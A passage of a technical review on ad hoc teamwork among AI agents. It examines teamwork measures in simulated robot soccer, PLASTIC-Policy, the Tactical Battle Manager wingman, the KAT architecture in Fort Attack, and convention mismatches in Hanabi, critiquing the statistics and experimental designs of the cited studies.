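Playing more games makes the average goal difference more precise, but it still reflects both individual skill and teamwork. MacAlpine and colleagues used a form of substitution when they replayed the 3D challenge with different versions of their own agent and the same other entrants. Their original agent had an average goal difference of 0.78, while a version that dribbled and never kicked had one of 1.37, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The researchers suggest that their agent was more skilled than most of its teammates, so it did better by keeping the ball than by passing.

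In 2D, they credited their agent's flexible choice of roles with raising its average from 1.47 to 1.66. The standard errors are 0.16 and 0.15, so the difference may be due to chance.

MacAlpine and Stone proposed to subtract skill from the score. They first play whole teams of copies against each other. Let $G(a,b)$ be the average number of goals by which a team of agent $a$ beats a team of agent $b$. With $N$ entrants and $K$ on each side, the goal difference to expect from skill alone is

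$$\text{skill}(a) = \frac{1}{K(N-1)} \sum_{b \neq a} G(a,b),$$

and the teamwork score is the agent's actual average in mixed matches minus this figure.

In the four-player example, two copies of A beat two copies of B by 2 goals, of C by 4 and of D by 6, so A's skill figure is 12/6 = 2. If no players get in each other's way, A's average is also 2, so its teamwork score is 0. If A and B get in each other's way, both score −1 for teamwork. C and D then score +1 without playing any differently, because one team's goal difference rises by as much as the other's falls.

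To test the measure, MacAlpine and Stone built ten agents, two at each of five walking speeds. In each pair, one agent left the ball to a closer teammate and the other chased it anyway. The fastest ball-chaser came third on plain goal difference, ahead of three cooperative agents. On the teamwork score, all five cooperative agents ranked above all five ball-chasers.

When agents' speeds varied more, the score favoured slow agents, and one slow ball-chaser ranked above several cooperative agents. The researchers corrected for this by adding reference agents that differed in speed but had the same teamwork. Another weakness is that the skill figure comes from whole teams, so it includes how well copies of an agent work together. A developer who perfects teamwork among those copies raises the agent's skill figure and may lower its teamwork score.

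### Half field offense

Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, used the substitution design in half field offense, a short version of 2D simulated soccer. Attackers try to score against a goalkeeper and other defenders in one half of the field. The attack fails if the ball leaves that half, the defence captures it or 50 seconds pass without a goal. The limited version has two attackers against two defenders, and the full version has four against five, with the goalkeeper counted as a defender.

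The learner replaced one attacker in a team chosen at random from agent2d and six of the top eight teams in the 2013 2D competition. Their developers had not designed them to play with newcomers. Because some of the programs work properly only with eleven players, the researchers ran the whole team and kept moving the extra players to the other end of the field.

The learner chose from a short list of ready-made moves. With the ball, it could shoot, dribble a short or long way, or pass to a particular teammate. Without the ball, it could stay put or move in relation to the ball, the goal, or the nearest teammate or opponent. All the strategies compared used these moves, so differences in kicking or running skill could not explain the results.

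### How PLASTIC-Policy works

PLASTIC-Policy prepares a separate policy for each past team and decides during play which one to use. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, describe the method in more detail:

1. The learner plays 100,000 attacks with each team. It records every situation $s$, its own action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. A goal earns 1,000, a failed attack costs 1,000 and each time step costs 1.
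2. From these records, it learns a policy $\pi_k$ for team $k$ by fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each action's long-term value using the rule $Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. It also keeps the records as examples of how the team moves.
3. In a new match, the learner sees the situation change from $s$ to $s'$. For each past team, it finds the stored situation closest to $s$ and looks up what happened next.
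4. It compares that stored outcome with $s'$, one measurement at a time. Assuming normally distributed noise, it turns each difference into a probability and multiplies them to get $q_k$, an estimate of how likely team $k$ was to move this way.
5. It updates its belief in each team, with $\eta = 0.1$, and rescales the beliefs to add up to one:

$$p_{t+1}(k) \propto p_t(k)\,\big[1 - \eta(1 - q_k)\big].$$

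6. It follows the policy for the team it now considers most likely, then returns to step 3.

The update shifts weight between teams much more slowly than Bayes' rule. Suppose $q_k$ is 0.8 for one team and 0.2 for another. Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 4, but this rule multiplies them by 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. Reaching odds of 81 to 1 takes 70 such observations instead of four. But a single observation with $q_k = 0$ cuts a team's weight by only 10%, whereas Bayes' rule would eliminate the team. Barrett and colleagues chose this rule because the nearest stored situation may be a poor match, and a good candidate will sometimes make a bad prediction.

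The slow update delays certainty more than it delays the choice of policy. In the limited game, the correct team was ranked most likely in 90% of trials after five attacks, but its probability took more than 15 attacks to pass 90%. Recognition therefore took several attacks with the same team and mostly came too late to help in the first attack.

### Scoring rates

The researchers compared PLASTIC-Policy with several alternatives:

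- The correct policy belongs to a learner that is told which team it has joined.
- The random policy is one of the seven, chosen without looking at the team.
- The combined policy comes from pooling the experience with all seven teams.
- The bandit tries different policies and judges each by whether the attack ends in a goal.
- In "down one", the team plays without the learner.

The table gives the exact scoring rates that the two papers report.

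| Strategy | Two against two | Four against five |
|---|---|---|
| Down one | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| Combined policy | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| Bandit, after 100 attacks | 0.377 | 0.341 |
| Bandit, after a long run | 0.418 (about 10,000 attacks) | 0.357 (about 20,000 attacks) |

The experiments had 1,000 trials, each a series of attacks with one team. If a rate is calculated from one attack per trial, its 95% margin of error is about 0.03.

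Barrett and Stone show PLASTIC-Policy's own rates only as curves. Within 25 attacks, it did about as well as the correct policy. The plots run from 0.34 to 0.44 in the limited game and from 0.30 to 0.38 in the full game, so its lead over the combined policy in the full game was at most about 0.03. Barrett and Stone found this lead statistically significant from the third attack on. With 1,000 attacks per strategy, significance would require a gap of about 0.04, so their test probably pooled results from several attacks.

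Most of the benefit came from having another competent attacker. In the full game, adding a learner with the combined policy raised the scoring rate by 0.06 over playing one player short, and recognising the team added at most half that amount. The combined policy is also a weak baseline in one respect, because it acts only on the current situation. A single policy with memory might have learned to tell the teams apart.

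In *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Robot Soccer*, Barrett and Stone (2014) report a pilot study that measured how much choosing the wrong policy hurts performance. They trained a learner with each of three teammates for the two-against-two game, then tested every policy with every teammate. Base is the program they built their learner on. Each rate comes from 10,000 games, with a margin of error of about 0.01.

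| Teammate in the game | Policy learned with Base | With Yushan | With Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.386 | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Yushan | 0.427 | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Helios | 0.478 | 0.489 | 0.698 |

The policy learned with a given teammate worked best with that teammate, but the gain was large only with Helios. Much of that gain came from the learner's position when it did not have the ball. Before the researchers tuned that position, the policy learned with Helios scored 0.411. An agent that copied its Helios teammate's behaviour fit in with the team but helped it less, scoring 0.292.

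### What the learner knew and saw

In the 2015 experiment, the learner joined the same seven teams it had practised with, but was not told which team it had joined. The experiment therefore tests how well the learner recognises a familiar team, but not how well it would play with a new one. Barrett and colleagues did test unseen teammates in a grid game about catching prey, using a different version of the method, which learns models of individual teammates.

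The learner's view was also almost unrestricted, so the experiments hardly tested partial observability. Half field offense can be run with full or partial views, and the 2D simulator normally sends each player noisy information about nearby objects. In these experiments, the learner received the exact positions, directions and speeds of all the players and the ball. It did not receive its teammates' actions directly, but it could see where everyone had moved.

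In the pilot study, Barrett and Stone planned to use the simulator's noisy measurements in later work. In 2015 they still used exact values to make learning simpler, and argued that noise would not change the nature of the problem because the other players already behaved unpredictably. This argument may hold for small measurement errors, but it is less convincing when a teammate is out of sight, because PLASTIC-Policy needs that teammate's position to recognise the team and to calculate how open a pass is.

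## Military simulation with unmanned vehicles

In simulated air combat, aircraft have to plan around opponents they often cannot see, so a limited view is part of the problem from the start, unlike in the half field offense experiments. But most of this research is about recognising opponents, and the teammates are usually familiar.

### The survey's air combat example

Mirsky and colleagues describe the tasks in military simulations as combat and search with unmanned vehicles, citing only *Active Behavior Recognition in Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, by Alford and colleagues (2015). Their summary of that paper mentions an algorithm for classifying agents' behaviour in an air combat simulator but no search task, so it does not support the reference to search.

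An earlier prototype by members of the same group also has no search task. *Case-Based Behavior Recognition to Facilitate Planning in Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Borck, Karneeb and colleagues, 2014) describes two scenarios in which a pilot and an unmanned wingman face two opponents. They attack in one and defend an area in the other.

The wingman has a complete record of its own side's actions, but it knows an opponent's position only when its own radar or an ally's detects that opponent. It infers the opponent's actions from these incomplete tracks, then assigns the opponent one of five behaviours: aggressive without regard for its own safety, aggressive but careful, defensive, passive, or oblivious to nearby enemies. These behaviours are lasting tendencies, much like types. Borck and colleagues expected tendencies to be easier to recognise than specific plans when information is scarce.

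The wingman compares the observed aircraft $q$ with stored examples of known behaviour, called cases, and adopts the behaviour of the most similar case $c$:

$$\text{sim}(q,c) = -\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{f \in N} \delta\,\sigma(q_f, c_f)}{|N|} \;-\; \beta\,\frac{\sum_{f \in M} \sigma(q_f, c_f)}{|M|}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the distance between two values of the same feature. $N$ contains features of single time steps, such as the share of known aircraft that the opponent is tracking, and $M$ contains features that summarise the opponent's whole record. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to one, and $\delta$ discounts older observations. A perfect match scores zero, and all other scores are negative.

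Borck and colleagues describe an opponent that follows one of two friendly aircraft for ten seconds and then turns away. They state that the wingman would match this opponent to an aggressive case rather than a passive one, but their formula gives the opposite result. The formula ignores any feature that appears in only one of the two records being compared. The passive case and the opponent have only one feature in common, that each is still armed, so the distance between them is zero. The aggressive case has more features in common with the opponent, but some of their values differ, so the distance is greater than zero.

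Ignoring missing features makes sense when the cause is a gap in radar coverage, but it favours cases that contain little information. A penalty for missing features might correct this. Borck and colleagues were still choosing the weights and had not run any experiments.

A follow-up system by the same group also estimated each opponent's goal. Knowing the goal improved recognition of the opponent's policy, and the system could often correct a wrong assumption about it. *Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains* (2021) later presented a method for distinguishing five aerial manoeuvres from partial flight paths.

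### How the Tactical Battle Manager works

Borck and colleagues designed their recogniser as part of the Tactical Battle Manager, a program that controls one unmanned wingman. The 2017 version used simple expert-written rules instead of stored cases. Its developers, from the US Naval Research Laboratory and the company Knexus Research, found that more advanced algorithms often improved a component but slowed the whole system too much to be worthwhile.

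The program repeats five steps:

1. It pools observations. If $s_i^t$ is the set of objects that aircraft $i$ can see at time $t$, every aircraft on the team receives the combined set $s_{\text{team}}^t = \bigcup_i s_i^t$.
2. It estimates which aircraft each opponent is concerned with, and whether the opponent is attacking or evading.
3. It predicts the next few moments with a fast, simplified simulator, assuming that every aircraft continues its current plan.
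4. It compares the prediction with what happens, and looks for aircraft that have changed plan or left their expected positions. It also checks whether the situation as a whole has departed from the prediction.
5. If a departure matters, it changes its goal or makes a new plan. It tries out possible plans in the same simulator and picks the one whose outcome best fits its goal.

For the second step, the program measures the angle between an opponent's heading and each aircraft the opponent might be targeting, and chooses the aircraft for which this angle varies least. Suppose over four observations the angle to one aircraft is 2, 4, 3 and 3 degrees, and the angle to another is 10, 25, 40 and 55 degrees. The standard deviations are about 0.7 and 16.8 degrees, so the program chooses the first aircraft. If two aircraft fly close together, their angles will vary by similar amounts, and the program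 may not be able to tell which one is the target.

Pooling gives every teammate the same current observations, but an opponent outside everyone's sensor range stays hidden. The simplified simulator also assumes that all aircraft can see everything, so it may predict that an opponent will react to an aircraft the opponent has not noticed. The difficulty with private histories therefore arises again, this time with opponents.

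### What the experiment measured

The developers tested the program in matches between two teams of four aircraft. They used 100 random starting arrangements and ran each twice, with the teams swapping positions. A run ended when one side had lost all its aircraft or after 20 minutes.

The full system played against scripted agents that former pilots had helped to design, and against six weakened versions of itself.

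| Opposing team | Full system won | Opponent won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | 165 | 5 | 30 |
| Recognition only in the first 15 seconds | 99 | 63 | 38 |
| Random predictions | 112 | 50 | 38 |
| One departure detector instead of seven | 124 | 53 | 23 |
| Simpler choice of goals | 118 | 54 | 28 |
| Simpler plans | 106 | 67 | 27 |
| All five parts simplified | 127 | 50 | 23 |

The full system won 99 runs and lost 63 against the version that stopped recognising behaviour after the first 15 seconds, so continued recognition helped. The lead of 36 wins was the smallest in the table. The weakened version kept its initial estimates, so the comparison measures only the value of updating them, not the value of recognition as a whole.

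The effects of the components are not additive. Reducing the detectors alone lowered performance almost as much as simplifying all five components, perhaps because a system that notices few departures seldom uses its other components to make a new plan. The version with all five simplified still beat the scripted agents by 133 wins to 23, so most of the advantage over the scripts came from the basic design.

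### Whether the wingman is an ad hoc teammate

Before each mission, the wingman receives a briefing about its team and its opponents. It assumes the team information is correct, but the information about opponents may be wrong. The team briefing names the leader and gives each teammate's capabilities and preferred tactics.

This briefing conflicts with the assumption of no prior coordination because it settles who leads and which goals and tactics the team starts with. The information it gives about teammates would not by itself rule out ad hoc teamwork, since Mirsky and colleagues allow the learner to know some of its teammates' policies or goals, for example from an expert who has worked with them.

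The experiment was even further from ad hoc teamwork, because all four aircraft on a side ran the same version of the program, as in self-play.

Some of the problem remains, including a shared objective, limited sensors on each aircraft, and a human leader whose actions the wingman cannot control. The wingman must also anticipate its teammates, so it includes friendly aircraft in its predictions.

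The program was intended to work with a human leader. Parry (2017), in *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials*, describes simulated missions in which an operator controls the lead aircraft and communicates with wingmen that each run the program. A wingman can choose new goals for itself when it cannot reach the operator. According to Parry, expert pilots in initial studies were positive about trusting the program with an aircraft under their command. Their attitude is relevant to whether pilots would use the program, but it is not evidence of how well a team of humans and automated wingmen performs.

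The developers could easily have run a substitution test with the agents they already had. They could have placed one aircraft running the Tactical Battle Manager among three scripted ones, then compared the team's results with those of four scripted aircraft. To make this a test of ad hoc teamwork, they would also have had to leave the teammates' tactics out of the briefing.

The Autonomous Squad Member, a related project, controls a simulated ground vehicle that supports a squad of people and robots. It is closer to ad hoc teamwork because it infers, from its observations and from language, what the squad members are doing and trying to achieve. It then changes its own goal to suit. Its role is limited to support, so it could not replace one of the human members.

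### Fort Attack and a learner that reasons with rules

Fort Attack is a clearer test. In this simple combat game, three guards defend a fort against three attackers, and the learner replaces one guard. *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023) uses the game to test KAT, an architecture that combines logical rules with quickly learned predictions of what other agents will do.

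The logic is non-monotonic, so new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, the learner assumes by default that attackers usually spread out. If its observations conflict with this, a special rule lets it drop the default and consider that the attackers are making a joint attack from the front. Other rules describe what actions do and when they are possible. The learner uses these rules to compute a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches its goal.

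KAT predicts other agents' actions with small decision trees. Each tree predicts whether an agent will take one particular action, using a few features such as an agent's distance from the fort. Dodampegama and Sridharan trained the trees on 10,000 observations of simple hand-written policies.

During play, the learner chooses among its models of each agent. Every model $m$ of agent $i$ starts with a score of 100. When the model predicts the wrong action, the learner subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the error:

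$$\text{score}_{i,m} \leftarrow \text{score}_{i,m} - \left(|\ell - \hat\ell_m| + \frac{|o - \hat o_m|}{10}\right).$$

Here $\ell$ and $o$ are the agent's actual location and orientation, and $\hat\ell_m$ and $\hat o_m$ are the predicted ones. An error of 2 units in location counts as much as an error of 20 units in orientation. The learner then uses the model with the best score.

This resembles Bayesian type inference, but KAT's scores can all fall together, which can reveal that the right type is missing from the list. If no model fits over several steps, the learner trains a new one.

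Dodampegama and Sridharan first tested KAT with all agents in full view. The other five agents followed a random mix of policies, either the hand-written ones or neural networks supplied with the game. Only the networks were unfamiliar to the learner. The table gives the percentage of games the guards won.

| Other agents | Fixed models | Selection with equal penalties | Full KAT |
|---|---|---|---|
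| Hand-written policies | 63 | 68 | 73 |
| Neural networks | 47 | 45 | 55 |

The full version did best in both cases. But if each figure comes from 150 games, as the experiment description suggests, differences of up to about 11 points could be due to chance. The results are consistent with a moderate benefit, including with unfamiliar agents, but do not establish one. They also do not isolate how much the learner gained from training new models.

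### Telling teammates about hidden attackers

To limit what agents could see, Dodampegama and Sridharan added a forest where attackers could hide from the learner's two fellow guards. The learner could still see into the forest, whereas the difficulty in ad hoc teamwork under partial observability is usually that the learner's own view is restricted.

The learner had to decide when to pass on what it saw. It could alert a guard only if a hidden attacker was within that guard's range, and if several guards qualified, it could choose the closest. The learner planned as if the guard would respond, although the guard could ignore the message.

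The table gives the guards' winning percentages with and without messages.

| How the guards play | With messages | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written: stay near the fort | 73 | 58 |
| Hand-written: spread out | 19 | 8 |
| Network: stay in front of the fort | 79 | 85 |
| Network: block the fort | 42 | 41 |
| Network: spread out | 46 | 43 |
| Network: move away from the fort | 18 | 17 |

Messages clearly helped with the hand-written policies. They made no measurable difference with the four networks, which were the only unfamiliar teammates. The average there was 46.25% with messages and 46.5% without. Dodampegama and Sridharan nevertheless take the results as support for KAT's ability to adapt to partial observability.

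They suggest that hidden attackers mattered little to the guards that stay in front of the fort, because those guards attack continuously anyway. That may explain one row, but not the small differences in the other three. The networks may also have made little use of the messages. Recording how often each guard acted on a message would help to test this. The learner would also need to estimate how likely each teammate is to respond, because a message has no value if the guard ignores it.

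### The same method with a limited view in soccer

Dodampegama and Sridharan also tested KAT in half field offense, where they restricted each agent's view, including the learner's, to a cone in front of it. The learner joined attackers from five RoboCup teams, and all the defenders ran the agent2d program. The researchers trained the prediction models on only 300 episodes for each type of agent, far fewer than PLASTIC-Policy used. The models predicted 66% to 86% of actions correctly, depending on the team and the size of the game.

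The table gives the percentage of attacks that ended in a goal. "Rules only" is KAT without predictions of other agents, and "original team" has no learner.

| Game | KAT, full view | Rules only, full view | KAT, limited view | Original team, limited view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against two | 79 | 67 | 71 | 76 |
| Four against five | 30 | 26 | 18 | 20 |

Predicting the other agents raised the scoring rate by 12 points in the small game and 4 in the large one. Narrower views lowered KAT's rate by 8 points in the small game and 12 in the large one. The teammates and defenders also had limited views, so these drops include the effect on them as well as on the learner.

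Dodampegama and Sridharan call the differences between KAT and the original teams insignificant and attribute them mainly to noise. With 1,000 games for each figure, the 2-point difference in the large game could easily be due to chance, but the 5-point difference in the small game probably isn't. KAT came close to the player it replaced in both games, but its models had been trained on the same teams, so the experiment again tests cooperation with known teams.

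They also report that KAT matched PLASTIC in the small game (79% against 80%) and beat it in the large game (30% against 20%). They took the PLASTIC figures from earlier publications instead of running it themselves. Barrett and Stone's own plots show PLASTIC-Policy scoring only about half as often as those figures in the small game and more often in the large one. The experiments must have differed in important ways, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

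### Searching with an unfamiliar partner

GRIM, a goal-reasoning system for disaster relief, assigns unmanned aircraft to regions, and each aircraft flies a fixed search pattern over its region. The system changes its plans when vehicles join or leave, resources run low or priorities change. Because one system assigns the work, an aircraft does not have to predict what unfamiliar teammates will do, even when the team changes.

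Without a system like this, two aircraft may search the same places. Suppose two drones from different makers look for one survivor, who is equally likely to be in any of ten sectors in a row. Each drone searches one sector per step, starting from one end, and neither can see the other. If they start from opposite ends, they find the survivor after 3 steps on average. If they start from the same end, they need 5.5 steps on average. A learner that picks its end at random averages 4.25 steps.

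The learner cannot recognise its partner's search pattern from the sectors it visits, because an empty sector looks the same whether or not the partner has searched it. Suppose the learner instead spends the first step asking where its partner started, while the partner keeps searching. If the learner understands the answer and starts from the opposite end, the average falls to 3.5 steps, including the step spent asking.

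## Hanabi hints and the conventions that give them meaning

A drone that asks where its partner started benefits only if it understands the answer. In Hanabi, the rules guarantee that every player understands a hint's literal content, but it is difficult to work out why a partner chose to give it.

### The rules

Two to five players work together to build five piles of cards, one in each colour, going up in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players hold five cards each, or four in games with four or five players. They hold them facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

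The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one partner's hand that matches it. There must be at least one. This costs a token.
- Discard a card. This returns a token, and players can do it only when the team has fewer than eight.
- Play a card. If it is the next card for its colour, it goes on the pile. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Players may play a card without knowing what it is.

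After discarding or playing, the player draws a new card. Completing a pile also returns a token. The game ends when the team completes all five piles or loses its third life. It also ends after somebody draws the last card and every player has taken one more turn. The team scores one point for each card on the piles, up to 25, or 0 if it lost all three lives.

Hints are too scarce to identify every card. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team aiming for 25 points can give at most 29 hints. In a two-player game, 40 cards leave the players' hands by the time the deck runs out. Only two turns remain after that, so at least 23 of the 40 must go on the piles, and the team can discard at most 17. The eight starting hint tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed piles make 29. Identifying a card takes two hints, one for its colour and one for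 its number. Although one hint can cover several cards, players who want a high score have to infer more from hints than their literal content.

### One hint, two meanings

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing, and the red pile has only its 1. Bob sees no red cards in Alice's hand or in the discard pile. Alice says "red" and points to Bob's oldest card.

Bob learns from the hint's literal content that this card is red and his other four are not. Nine red cards are still unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a red 2 would fit on the pile, so on this information alone, the card has a 2/9 chance of being playable, or about 22%.

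Now suppose both players follow the convention that a hint about a single card means "play it". Alice would then give this hint only if the card was a red 2, so Bob plays it.

Under a different convention, players normally discard their oldest card, and a hint about that card means they should keep it. The 5 is the only red card without a spare copy, so Bob concludes that his oldest card is the red 5. He keeps it and discards another card when he needs to.

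Either convention lets Bob identify the card exactly from a single hint. But if Alice and Bob follow different conventions, he identifies the wrong card:

| Bob's card | Alice means | Bob understands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | play | play | The red pile grows to 2. |
| Red 2 | play | save | Bob keeps the card, and the team has spent a token for nothing. |
| Red 5 | save | save | Bob keeps the card until the pile reaches 4. |
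| Red 5 | save | play | The team loses a life and its only red 5, so it can score at most 24. |

Bob's inference has the same form as the Bayesian updates for recognising teammates. If $c$ is a possible card and $\pi_A$ is Alice's policy, then

$$P(c \mid \text{hint}) \propto P(c)\, \pi_A(\text{hint} \mid c).$$

The convention affects Bob's inference through $\pi_A$. If Bob thinks Alice is equally likely to follow either convention, and that she would always give the hint when it applied, the odds are 2 to 1 that he holds a red 2, because the deck has two red 2s and only one red 5. If he plays the card, he has a one-in-three chance of losing a life, but he will learn which convention Alice uses. He could also wait for Alice to say "2" or "5", which uses another token but requires no convention.

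Actual conventions are more elaborate. FireFlower, a hand-written program, usually treats a hint as an instruction to play, but a hint about the oldest unprotected card usually means "save", with many exceptions. Players on the website hanab.live use a published collection called the H-group conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that these are not a single strategy and that players often mix and adapt them within a game.

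### Messages without hints, and hints without their literal meaning

Every move in Hanabi is public, so plays and discards can also convey information. FireFlower sometimes discards a known playable card to signal that its partner holds the other copy. A player can also learn from not receiving a hint, if a partner would have given one in a different situation.

Experienced players combine these inferences in a move called a finesse. Suppose the red pile is empty and the white pile needs a 2. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, but Carol will probably take it for the white one and play it. Bob, who plays before Carol, sees this risk. He assumes Alice knows what she is doing and infers that he must hold the red 1, so he plays his newest card, where such a card would normally be. Carol can then play her red 2, and one token has led to two cards being played. If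 Bob doesn't make the inference and Carol plays the red 2, the team loses a life. Bard and colleagues see such inferences as a use of theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others to predict or interpret their actions.

At the other extreme, HatBot's hints have almost nothing to do with the cards they describe. In a five-player game, a player can address a hint to any of four partners and name either a colour or a number, which makes eight kinds of hint. A player can also recommend eight actions to each partner, who can play or discard any of four cards. HatBot numbers these actions from 0 to 7, adds up the numbers of the actions it recommends to the four partners, divides the sum by 8 and uses the remainder to choose the kind of hint.

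For example, recommendations 3, 6, 1 and 5 add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. The partner whose recommendation is 5 can see the other three hands and work out that their recommendations are 3, 6 and 1. These add up to 10, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 7 − 2 = 5. The other partners can do the same, so a single hint gives all four a recommendation. A newcomer who doesn't know the code learns only the colour or number named in the hint.

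### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a benchmark and released the Hanabi Learning Environment, a free program for running experiments. By default, the program records what past hints have revealed about each card, so agents do not have to remember it.

"The Hanabi Challenge" sets two separate challenges. In the self-play challenge, one learning process controls all the players to maximise their score. One version of this challenge limits training to 100 million turns, and the other has no limit.

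In the ad hoc challenge, an agent joins unfamiliar partners drawn from a pool. It first receives records of ten games that these partners played among themselves, then replaces one of them for a single game. Its memory is wiped before the next trial. In larger games, all the partners are copies of one agent, so a bad result cannot be due to incompatibility among them.

The table gives the average self-play scores that Bard and colleagues reported. The first four programs follow hand-written rules and the last three learned to play.

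| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |

WTFWThat uses a code similar to HatBot's. Rainbow trained for 100 million turns and remembered only the last action. ACHA had a longer memory and trained for 20 billion turns. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post announcing the project, puts this at roughly 300 million games. BAD calculated what each action revealed to everyone about the hidden cards.

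In 2019, hand-written rules were therefore still ahead in games with three or more players. Ordinary self-play training has since scored above 24 for every number of players, so these scores are out of date.

### What happened when agents changed partners

To illustrate the ad hoc challenge, Bard and colleagues took ten ACHA agents from separate training runs and one Rainbow agent, and ran 1,000 games with every pairing. In the two-player game, the agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply with other partners, in some cases to almost zero. *A Cooperative Benchmark* reports an average of 2 or 3 points when ACHA agents from different training runs played together, compared with 5.1 for a simple program that gives hints at random. Results were similar in the four-player game, where one agent joined three copies of another.

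The fall looks steeper because a team that loses all its lives scores 0. Much of the earlier research gave such teams credit for the cards they had already played, and Bard and colleagues found that the choice of scoring rule matters a lot when partners misunderstand each other. None of the agents used the ten sample games, so the experiment tested whether their conventions happened to match, not whether an agent could learn a partner's conventions.

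The appendix to *The Hanabi Challenge* shows how different those conventions were. It records how often the receiver of a hint took each possible action on the next turn. The table below gives the most common response to each colour hint in two ACHA runs of the two-player game. Card 5 is the newest.

| Hint | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Red | discard card 4 (38%) | play card 5 (97%) |
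| Yellow | discard card 4 (45%) | play card 2 (94%) |
| Green | discard card 4 (37%) | play card 4 (99%) |
| White | discard card 4 (44%) | play card 4 (98%) |
| Blue | discard card 4 (44%) | play card 2 (95%) |

In the first run, the colour made little difference, and a colour hint often led to a discard. In the second run, the colour indicated which card to play. If an agent from the first run hints "red" to one from the second, the receiver will almost always play its newest card, whatever it is, and a few such mistakes would end the game.

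### The gap in ordinary training today

Self-play scores have improved since 2019, but separate runs still produce agents that misunderstand each other. In a two-player comparison from November 2026, Chirra and colleagues report that agents trained by ordinary self-play with independent PPO, a version of PPO, average 24.53 when paired with themselves and 15.63 when paired with agents from other runs. Each pairing played 1,024 games, but there were only four trained policies. The standard error of the cross-run average is 2.13, so the true average could be several points higher or lower.

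The policies came from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, whose own two-player averages were almost the same. They also tested larger teams, with every seat filled from a different run:

| Players | Self-play | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

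Two-player scores varied widely between pairings. Forkel and colleagues report a standard error of 1.89 for the average over twelve pairings, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Some runs evidently reached fairly compatible conventions and others did not. Larger teams probably do worse because more pairs of players have to understand each other (six in a team of four, compared with one in a team of two), and one player who keeps misreading hints can lose all three lives for everybody. Nearly every game with four or five players must have ended with all three lives lost.

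Changes to the training method can close most of this gap, so it describes ordinary training rather than a limit of the game.

### Why separate runs disagree

When conventions work equally well in self-play, agents settle on one by chance and training then reinforces it, as with the robots that swerve left or right.

Suppose either Bob's newest card or his oldest card is playable, with equal probability, and Alice can say "red" or "blue". At the start of training, Bob responds almost at random, but he happens to play the newest card after "red" 51% of the time and the oldest card after "blue" 51% of the time. When the newest card is playable, "red" succeeds 51% of the time and "blue" 49%, so Alice learns to say "red" slightly more often. This makes "red" a better sign that the newest card is playable, so Bob learns to play that card more often when he hears it. The advantage grows until "red"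 always means the newest card and "blue" always means the oldest.

If Bob starts at 49% instead, the same process leads to the opposite code. Either code works every time in self-play, but two players using different codes fail every time.

Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike, so swapping colours in any convention gives another with the same self-play score. In the second ACHA run, one colour meant card 5, two meant card 2 and two meant card 4. There are 5!/(1! × 2! × 2!) = 30 equally good ways to assign the colours to this pattern. Conventions from different runs can also differ by more than a swap of colours, as those from the two ACHA runs did.

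A safer convention may exist, but agents trained by self-play will not settle on it if it scores slightly less, just as jointly trained agents do not choose the 0.9 lever in the ten-lever game.

Bard and colleagues found that Rainbow agents from different runs learned nearly identical strategies, and mostly used number hints to signal that the newest card was playable. They suspect that Rainbow's very short memory left few strategies to choose from, and that early failures gave every run much the same starting point. Rainbow scored lower than ACHA in self-play, although many of ACHA's runs settled on weak conventions and about a third of its two-player runs seemed stuck below 15 points. A poor convention can be hard to leave because neither player gains by changing alone. In the extreme case, if Bob ignores hints, Alice has no reason to choose them carefully, which gives Bob no reason to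 start using them.

### Compared with soccer

Hanabi has exact rules and needs no judges to score it. Games also run quickly. The Hanabi Learning Environment takes about 0.1 milliseconds per turn, and Forkel and colleagues can evaluate a pair of policies over 5,000 games in about a quarter of a second. By comparison, the first three drop-in competitions with NAO robots had 38 games in total. As in simulated soccer, a researcher can replace one player and repeat the test until chance hardly affects the average.

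Soccer robots could send radio messages while they walked or kicked, but giving a hint in Hanabi takes a turn and a token that the team could have used differently. The robots sometimes sent false positions, whereas a Hanabi hint is always literally true, so any misunderstanding must come from how players interpret each other. Hanabi therefore tests conventions more cleanly than robot soccer does, but it doesn't test how players handle unreliable messages.

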